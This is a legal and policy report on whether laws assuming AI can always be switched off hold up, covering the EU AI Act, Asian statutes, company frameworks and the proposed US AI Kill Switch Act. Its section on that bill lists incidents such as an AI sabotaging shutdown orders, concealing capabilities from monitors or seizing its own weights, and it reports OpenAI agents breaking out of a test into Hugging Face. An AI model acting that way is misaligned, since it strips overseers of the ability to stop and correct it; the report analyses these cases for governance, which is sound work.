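# Laws and Legal Arguments That Assume AI Can Always Be Switched Off

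## What switching off an AI system involves

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and many legal arguments about who should answer for the harm it does, assume that a person bound by law can stop an AI system, everywhere it runs, when it proves harmful. This report calls that assumption the *shutdown premise*. Legislators rely on it when they require off switches, and regulators rely on it when they order companies to take products down. Whether the premise holds in a given case depends on what the system consists of, who has copies of it, and which of several acts "switching off" refers to.

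### Models, programs and agents

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of openly released models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples its developers supply. The weights are stored in files, which do nothing on their own. Running the trained model to produce an output is called *inference*. When a user sends a question, a computer performs arithmetic on the question and the weights to produce an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do this.

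It therefore matters who has a model's weights. The provider of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. In between, a developer may privately give a copy to a particular customer or partner. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a host can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

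A model is also only one part of the product that people use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. An *agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a payment account.

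The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it. An ordinary program that holds the password to the mail account sends the email. That program will stop if someone revokes the password or cuts the connection, whatever text the model generates. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the program's links to its tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms typically control them, and none is sufficient alone. The program can still carry out instructions it has already received after someone switches off the model's servers. Switching off the program's server leaves the model running for everyone else, and somebody can start the program again on another machine.

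### Six acts under one name

Suppose a company called Northgate has trained a customer-service model called Deskhand, which it hosts and sells access to. A furniture shop has used the model to build an agent that answers complaints, pays refunds and books deliveries. A bank has licensed a copy of the weights and runs Deskhand itself, because it does not want its customers' letters on anyone else's servers. A journalist then finds that Deskhand, if prompted in a certain way, discloses other customers' home addresses. Northgate could do any of the following and truthfully say that it had switched something off.

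| Act | What Northgate does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping inference | Halts the process that generates answers on its servers | Refunds already in the shop's queue; weights that Northgate can load again at any time; the bank's copy |
| Cutting one user's access | Cancels the shop's key | Deskhand for every other customer, and for the shop too if it opens a second account |
| Withdrawing the product | Ends all further supply | The bank's copy, which Northgate supplied last year |
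| Recalling copies | Gets the bank to return or disable its copy | Northgate's own weights, and any backup the bank overlooked |
| Deleting the weights | Erases every file it can find | Files it cannot find; smaller models that others trained on Deskhand's answers |
| Decommissioning | Takes Deskhand out of service and helps its customers replace it | Addresses already disclosed; wrong entries in the shop's records that nobody has noticed |

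Companies do not use these words uniformly. In OpenAI's developer documentation, "shutdown" means that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The definition does not cover what happens to the weights. A company can also remove a model from one product and keep it available in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it available through the API.

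The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, is more precise, but its definitions have limits. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, once deployers have it. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, a letter from Northgate asking the bank to disable its copy would seem to count as a recall measure whether or not the bank complied. The Act's term "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so on a literal reading the definition of recall does not cover a system that only hobbyists have at home.

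*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that deleting a model is as final as deleting an ordinary file usually is. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers train models on many machines at once and save numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that no copy remains, and a developer that wanted to keep one could extract it far more easily than a thief could.

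Decommissioning an AI system, in the narrow sense, means destroying the model and its associated data and equipment. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of what developers can do about a dangerous model after release, uses the word this way. The wider sense, which is more useful here, also includes dealing with whatever depended on the system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues for this sense because workflows, corrupted records and lost skills outlast the software. One of its two cases is weak, since Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how an abandoned Amazon hiring tool affected the company's later recruitment. The other, which is solid, concerns a risk-scoring algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used on childcare benefits from 2013 to 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families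 of fraud. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

### The five conditions

The shutdown premise holds only if someone can find the system's copies (*location*), someone has the right to order the stop (*authority*), the order takes effect on every copy (*reach*), the effects of stopping are bearable (*consequences*), and the system stays off (*permanence*). Each of these five conditions can fail on its own, as Deskhand shows.

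Suppose an engineer leaves the bank with Deskhand's weights on a drive and runs the system for a small business that no one connects with it. A court could order her to stop, and she would obey and never run it again. Stopping would harm no one. The only requirement not met is location, because no one knows that the copy exists.

If every copy were back on Northgate's servers, location would no longer be a problem. One command would permanently end the disclosures, with little harm to anyone. But Northgate refuses to give it, and no agency has the statutory authority to make it do so. This gap in authority is realistic, since the United States government used an export-control order when it acted against two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing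 element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. Coding by language models is imprecise, but the finding is consistent with the reasoning that the power to order a stop is separate from the ability to carry it out.

Reach fails if a reseller abroad hosts Deskhand and the courts there decline to enforce a valid order from Northgate's home court to stop every copy, even though everyone knows where the servers are. A milder version occurs in ordinary business. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) records that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own services on February 19, 2026, while Google Cloud, which also offers them, listed later shutdown dates. Google was not defying anyone, so the episode shows only that a model can be off at its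 developer and still on somewhere else.

Switching off an AI system can harm people who depend on it. In a hypothetical case, a gas supplier has put Deskhand on its emergency line and dismissed the night operators. Northgate can find, reach and permanently stop every copy, and a regulator has the authority to order it to. Neither acts, because callers reporting a leak on a January night would get no answer. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They were predicting harm rather than reporting cases, but their proposal to arrange fallbacks in advance makes sense only if the danger is real.

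Permanence is the condition that shutdown announcements most easily obscure. Northgate stops every copy of Deskhand but keeps the weights, then goes bankrupt, and the buyer of its assets relaunches the system under another name. Anthropic undertakes in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can offer them again. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping the weights is harmless, and has some value for research, when a company retires a model to free computing capacity. But a court that wanted a dangerous model gone for good would have to order more than its retirement.

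The conditions are logically independent, but in practice they tend to fail together. If Northgate had published Deskhand's weights, the conditions of location, reach and permanence would probably all have failed, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. A leak can have the same effect without anyone deciding to publish the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers who release or lose their weights cannot decommission what others build with them.

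How much a failure matters depends on the harm. The premise is strict because it covers every copy, and many rules could work with less. If Northgate stopped nine in ten copies of Deskhand, it would prevent most of the disclosures, assuming each copy had about the same number of users. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say that taking a published model down from hosting sites puts a significant barrier in the way of casual misusers, though a determined person can still get a copy. If the model could help one such person cause a catastrophe, stopping nine copies in ten would be little better than stopping none.

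### Three ways a rule can rest on the premise

A rule may *require an off switch* by obliging someone, before any harm occurs, to build or maintain the means of stopping a system. Or it may *order a stop as a remedy*, as when a regulator tells a company to suspend, recall or delete a system after harm has occurred or come close. In his survey of AI instruments, Perez sorts stop provisions into public powers to order a halt, private duties to carry one out, and capacities built into the system. The built-in capacities fall under the first kind of rule, and the powers and duties mostly under the second.

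Other rules *presuppose lasting control*, but such a survey will miss them because they don't mention stopping. For example, a duty on Northgate to monitor how Deskhand behaves after sale and correct its faults makes sense only if Northgate can still change what its customers run.

The wording of these rules doesn't reveal that they assume a system can be stopped, so finding them takes a test. The test is to suppose that the system can't be stopped, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the rule still achieves its purpose. A law requiring shops to tell customers that they are writing to a machine passes easily, because a shop can comply whether or not anyone can switch Deskhand off. A duty to report serious incidents within fifteen days is a less clear case. The authority still learns of the danger and can warn the public, but if the report was meant to let someone intervene in the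 system, it no longer serves that purpose. Another rule might make Northgate pay for the harm Deskhand causes, so that Northgate will pull the model when claims mount. Victims can still collect while Northgate has money, but the incentive no longer works because Northgate can't pull the model.

A rule rests on the premise if its main purpose fails without the ability to stop the thing it governs, but not if it merely becomes less effective. Without this threshold, the test would catch too much, because almost any rule works a little worse when nobody can stop the thing it governs. Speed limits, for example, would work less well if the police could not stop cars. Applying the threshold requires a judgement about the rule's main purpose, and lawyers can reasonably differ on that.

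### What evidence can test the premise

The wording of laws, bills and legal arguments can show who assumes that AI can always be switched off, but not whether the assumption is true. The longest record of people trying to remove unwanted software concerns worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer without a user's help, and botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one operator's remote command. This record can show how long copies survive a determined effort to remove them, but their makers, unlike Northgate, designed them to spread or hide. Court orders against software in other people's hands are evidence about authority and reach, and the history of published weights is evidence about location and permanence. Old programs that other systems depend on are evidence about cost. The most direct evidence about AI comes from the times companies and governments have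 stopped a system, but the best-documented cases involve hosted models, for which the five conditions are easiest to meet.

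## Laws and standards in force that rely on an off switch

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known off-switch requirement in AI law, does not apply yet. It will require providers of high-risk systems to give the people overseeing a system a "stop" button that halts it. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or as safety components of products that EU law already regulates. In July 2026 legislators postponed the requirement through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The Act's powers for public authorities to order a stop kept their original start date.

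| Provision | What it provides | How it relies on stopping | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Providers must let the deployer's staff interrupt a high-risk system | Requires an off switch | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 20 | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Orders a stop as a remedy | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
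| Article 26(5) | Deployers must suspend their own use of a high-risk system that may present a risk | Orders a stop as a remedy | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Articles 79 to 82 | National authorities can require correction, withdrawal or recall | Orders a stop as a remedy | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 93 | The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Orders a stop as a remedy | August 2, 2026 |

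Where the table gives two dates, the earlier applies to AI used for the listed purposes and the later to AI in regulated products. The Act's general starting date is August 2, 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

National authorities can already order recalls of AI systems, but they have few rules to enforce with that power. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority can order a recall only after finding that a system breaks the Act, and the main duties on high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. Some older systems may never need a stop button, because the new duties cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

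### What the EU Act asks of each party

The European Commission's *Article 14* qualifies the duty to provide a stop button. Using a button to stop the system is the last of five abilities that overseers should have "as appropriate and proportionate". The others are understanding the system's limits, staying alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpreting its output, and disregarding or reversing a particular result. The provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible" or leave suitable ones to the deployer. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could therefore argue that an employer who is free to ignore the ranking hardly needs a button. That argument would be much weaker for a system that makes payments or moves machinery.

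Article 14 also assumes far less than the full shutdown premise, because the button only has to stop the installation that the overseer looks after. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can turn that copy off even if thousands of other people hold the same weights. Stopping a single installation raises harder problems, because an agent can be halted in several places and the Act does not define the "safe state" in which it must come to rest. If staff stop a purchasing agent after it has placed an order but before it has recorded it, someone has to notice the missing record and fix it. Perez points out that no public authority has power over the button.

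The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) also covers only its own use of the system. A business that had downloaded a system could suspend it as easily as one that rented it, but it may not know that it should. The duty begins when the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger because the law leaves the regulated company to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

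Article 20 requires more of the provider, who must act on systems already in other people's hands. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". A provider that hosts the system can do any of these itself, but one that has shipped copies needs its customers' help for everything except withdrawal. The duty can also pass to the wrong company, because a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, even if the original company still runs the underlying model. The original company must then give the new provider information and technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this help is for checking conformity, not for stopping the system.

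Under Article 79, a public authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk evaluates it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures itself and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measures count as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves a banned practice. Article 80 sets up a procedure for systems that their providers classified as not high-risk. If the Commission finds a national measure against a non-compliant system justified, Article 81 requires every member state to take restrictive measures too.

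Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The operator must take all appropriate measures to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". This wording describes a result, whereas the Act defines a recall by its aim. A provider that had lost control of copies of its system might therefore be able to carry out a recall under Article 79 but not to remove the risk, as Article 82 describes.

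The 2026 amendments moved some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The Office now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. It has the powers of a national market authority, including withdrawal and recall, and can impose daily penalties on a company that does not comply. These systems are mostly hosted products, which are the easiest to stop.

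*Article 93* gives the European Commission its power over models themselves. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that don't comply with a request can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for recall has to meet only the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission may open a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments instead.

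Under a voluntary Code of Practice that adds some detail for these models, signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they do not judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. An appendix to the Code lists, among the risks that signatories must consider, humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code therefore does not assume that a model can always be shut down. If humans did lose that ability, though, withdrawal and recall would be among the remedies least likely to work, which leaves the promise not to release the model in the first place.

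### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

Article 93 refers to recalling a model, but the Act defines recall only for AI systems. The definition has already changed once to suit software. In the Commission's original proposal, as it appears in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, recall meant getting a system returned to its provider. That works for a physical product, but someone who returns a file can keep a copy. The final Act added taking a system out of service and disabling its use to the definition.

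Neither addition specifies what the developer of an open-weight model must do. The developer could delete the files from its own page and ask other hosting sites to do the same, although in the Act's terms this is closer to withdrawal, since it ends further supply. It could revoke the licence, which would make continued use unlawful but not impossible. It could also write to the deployers it knows about, or publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. These steps might count as a recall even if most copies kept running. The Commission could ask for more, but it is hard to see what else the developer could do. Perez found no instrument addressed to model-hosting sites, so even removing files from those sites depends on their cooperation or on some other law.

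Legislators addressed this problem in one part of the 2026 amendments. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The explanatory text singles out providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, who can follow and act on reports of misuse. It adds that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. This sensibly takes account of what a provider can do, but it makes the duty to correct weakest where misuse is hardest to stop. The text also interprets only this prohibition and does not define recall for the rest of the Act.

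### Korea, China and Vietnam

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Under the same article, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that never built one would seem to have good cause not to comply. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

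The newer act imposes duties that don't mention stopping a system but depend on lasting control over it. Operators must manage risk throughout a system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and assign people to oversee high-impact AI. They could hardly do this for a system they could no longer reach. The minister can order an operator to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation, which would make this power slow to use in an emergency.

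China's rules grew out of its control of online information, and they mostly stop services and content. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the cause, for example by further training. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service is offered from abroad, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it. These measures do not require the provider to obey, so they partly avoid the problem of authority, but they would not affect model weights already on computers inside China.

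Rules for AI that imitates human companionship, in effect since July 15, 2026, come closer to a plan for shutdown. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Providers must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service, and notify users before it closes. Most of the other laws don't address how a stop affects the people using a system. App stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules, which gives the state another place to intervene, though an app removed from a store may remain on users' phones.

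Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, the most complete national law on who is responsible for stopping an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The state can also require suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the state can have them suspended or terminated in the meantime if it determines that they risk serious harm. The state can use this last power even if the company has not reported the danger, but the company or someone else must still be able to find and stop the system's copies.

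### Standards and company commitments

Non-binding texts tend to list stopping a system as one measure among several. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes a little further, describing mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system as already in place, with people assigned to use them. Most of the framework's other advice, such as measuring and documenting risks, would still be useful for a system that nobody could switch off.

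Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. The companies' own frameworks take the same approach. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of April 2026 relies on withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development at its highest risk threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

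Perez criticises all three for having no provision for a model already running. The criticism is fair, but this gap also makes the frameworks poor examples of an unstated assumption that AI can always be switched off. A decision not to release a model can succeed without any recall, and it is most valuable when nobody can reverse a release. The commitment depends on that assumption only if a company releases a model expecting to be able to withdraw it if the risk assessment proves wrong.

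Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard calls for developers to describe how they would roll back a system in use or turn off its features, and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. The laws seldom address how far such a change would reach. However, the standard does not require developers to build the capability they describe.

### Forty instruments and seven binding stops

Perez's survey of forty instruments gives some idea of how common these provisions are. He included national, regional and international texts that mainly govern AI systems or services, along with technical standards and corporate frameworks. He left out laws that regulate older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only prohibit an output. He counted a provision as a binding stop if it let an authority order an interruption, or required a private party to carry one out or make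 one possible. He did not count provisions for suspending a single user.

Seven instruments passed: the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, China's measures of 2023 and 2026, Vietnam's law, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. That customer must then stop using the system, but everyone else's copies stay on. Only the European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use.

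The figure of seven out of forty understates how common binding stops are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and another dozen are international texts, technical standards or corporate documents, most of which could not be legally binding. If the chatbot laws are counted once and only national and regional entries are included, the figure is seven out of sixteen. Perez was generous, however, in including Korea's newer act, because an order to "cease or correct" a violation may not require a halt. The survey also did not cover the Texas vehicle code, which gives the responsible department a binding power to stop an AI system by requiring it to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition.

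More importantly, he found that none of the seven explains how several parties should coordinate a stop. The EU Act tells the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the national authority whom to notify, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. In Korea, any central agency can request a stop and several kinds of recipient might receive the request, so two agencies could approach different companies about the same system. None of the seven addresses the servers, processors or power supply on which a deployed system runs.

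Cutting the power to an agent can corrupt the logs that investigators would need to find out what it did, but only China's 2026 measures contain even a partial duty to keep records when a service stops. None of the seven laws fully specifies when operation may resume. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic system under Article 26(5), for example, will not know what evidence would justify turning it on again.

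### Which rules survive without the premise

Most of these laws rely openly on being able to switch AI off. They use the words "stop", "suspend", "disable" and "recall", often with qualifications such as "when technically feasible" and "good cause". California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, do not give anyone the power to interrupt a model after a report. The reports can still inform the authorities, though nobody may be able to act on the information.

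Several rules would also still serve much of their purpose if nobody could stop every copy of a system. Article 14 would still give overseers the means to understand and overrule a system. The OECD principles and NIST's framework would lose one of many safeguards. Rules that stop only one deployer's use, or one service, don't depend on stopping every copy.

Article 79 lets an authority demand that an operator bring a system into compliance instead of recalling it. Both options are available for a hosted system, but once people have downloaded a system, the provider can neither correct nor recall their copies because it does not control them. It can still withdraw the system, but that only prevents future downloads. The same limits apply to Article 20 and to Vietnam's duty to fix, suspend or recall. None of these provisions presents shutdown as the only remedy, but they rely heavily on the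 premise that a system can be switched off, and they do so in the cases where that premise is least likely to hold.

The wording does not settle what happens in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has no procedure for stopping a model in use. Yet the technology commentator Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert about severe misalignment, and that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown. The framework also promises to halt development at the highest risk threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated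 test environments, but Perez records that development continued.

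## Proposed kill-switch laws and the systems they would miss

In 2024, two years before the current proposals in Congress, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Perez cites the bill as the legislative counterpart to rhetoric about off switches. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 of that year.

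The definition of a full shutdown required the developer to be able to halt the model's training, the model itself and its derivatives (modified versions), but only where the developer controlled them. A company that had published its model's weights could have complied by turning off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. This limit avoided requiring developers to do something they couldn't, but it excluded the copies that are hardest to stop.

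### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The idea returned in July 2026, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill came after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The bill's duties fall on a "covered entity" and concern a "covered technology", which is any AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company is a covered entity only if it meets three requirements:

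- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates.

The revenue requirement could exclude new models. The text allows "technology" to mean either a particular model or a continuing product such as ChatGPT. If it means a particular model, the provider of one released in March would owe no duties for it until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. A model replaced before then would never come under the law. If the term means a continuing product, this exclusion would mostly disappear.

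The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency, to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment. Under the rule, covered entities would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the technology. The bill does not define shutting down, but it lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, such as halting the programs that carry out an agent's instructions. The agency would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, so companies might have to comply with the binding rule before they had any guidance on what shutdown involves.

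When writing the rule, DHS must consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its functions, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill's term for this is a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which resembles the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 catalogue.

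### When the government could order a stop

DHS could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
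- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

Three of the four kinds of covered incident require no injury, so DHS could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But it could not act merely because a model was dangerous. If researchers showed that a model would help users attack a power grid, no covered incident would have occurred, because the model would be doing what its users asked.

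The sponsors' own examples show this gap. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic withdrawal. But the government acted against Anthropic's models over a way of bypassing their safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the four kinds. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The test arguably ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model, so it would still not meet the bill's requirement that the company offer the technology to others.

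Any order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must verify this through an audit, inspection or similar means. On verification, the bill is better than the laws already in force. Keeping the weights makes the stop reversible, though the bill does not specify what a company must show before it can restart the system.

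A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. However, the bill excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails when used would seem to count as such a defect.

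In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January.

### Four cases under the bill

Suppose that Northgate, the fictional company introduced earlier, used $150 million of computing power to develop Deskhand. The model has been available for two years, and Northgate's hosted service earned $800 million last year. The bill would apply differently depending on who has the weights.

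| Case | Is Northgate a covered entity? | What would an order to Northgate stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate hosts Deskhand and has given nobody a copy | Yes | Every copy |
| Northgate hosts Deskhand and has also published its weights | Yes | Northgate's own service only |
| Northgate has published the weights and hosts nothing | Probably not | Nothing, because DHS could not issue one |
| Northgate hosts Deskhand, and a thief runs a stolen copy | Yes, but the thief is not | Northgate's own service only |

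The bill works as its sponsors intend when Northgate hosts the only copies, because Northgate can find them all, DHS has the authority to order a stop, and the company's engineers can carry it out.

If Northgate also publishes the weights, its duty becomes ambiguous. The bill requires a covered entity to be able to shut down its "covered technology", without SB 1047's limit to copies that the developer controls. On a strict reading, Northgate would break the law as soon as someone downloaded Deskhand, because it could not shut down that copy. The bill would then effectively ban publishing weights, but only for companies that also run a large commercial service. On a narrower reading, Northgate would only have to be able to stop its own service. A court might well prefer the narrower reading because it avoids requiring the impossible, but that reading leaves the downloaded copies outside the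 law.

If Northgate only publishes the weights, the bill probably does not cover it, because a download page is not much like a programmatic interface or a hosted service and Northgate earns nothing from Deskhand. A cloud company that hosted the model could be a covered entity even if it had not trained it. But if a hundred hosting companies each earned $5 million from Deskhand, none would be covered, even though a single company earning the same $500 million would be.

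The stolen copy is the hardest case. The thief is not a covered entity and would be unlikely to obey an order anyway. If the stolen copy caused ten deaths that Northgate did not intend, DHS could find that a covered incident had occurred, but it could order only Northgate to act. Shutting down Northgate's service would cut off its paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. The proportionality requirement should deter DHS from giving such an order, but DHS would have no better order available under the bill.

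DHS could narrow some of these gaps. It would have to revise the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and consider how companies make model weights available. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to revise the definition of an incident. DHS also could not remove the exemption for companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Northgate could keep that exemption by publishing Deskhand under a licence that prohibited commercial use, however dangerous the model was.

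A revised definition could extend the law to publishers, but they still could not stop copies they had already released. The agency could do little about those copies beyond requiring developers to keep future models off the internet.

The bill also covers companies that build products on someone else's model. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that this makes it broader than state laws that cover only the models themselves. She reads it as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, not at ordinary business users, who cannot access the model itself and would rarely meet the revenue threshold. A large software company that rents its model could stop sending requests to it, but would need the developer's help to shut it down. Some businesses already use their contracts to ask AI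 vendors for a way to intervene.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a similar measure in September 2026 that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). He tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Senator Rand Paul objected, citing the risks and the need for a better understanding of AI regulation. Bolt (2026) defended the objection in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

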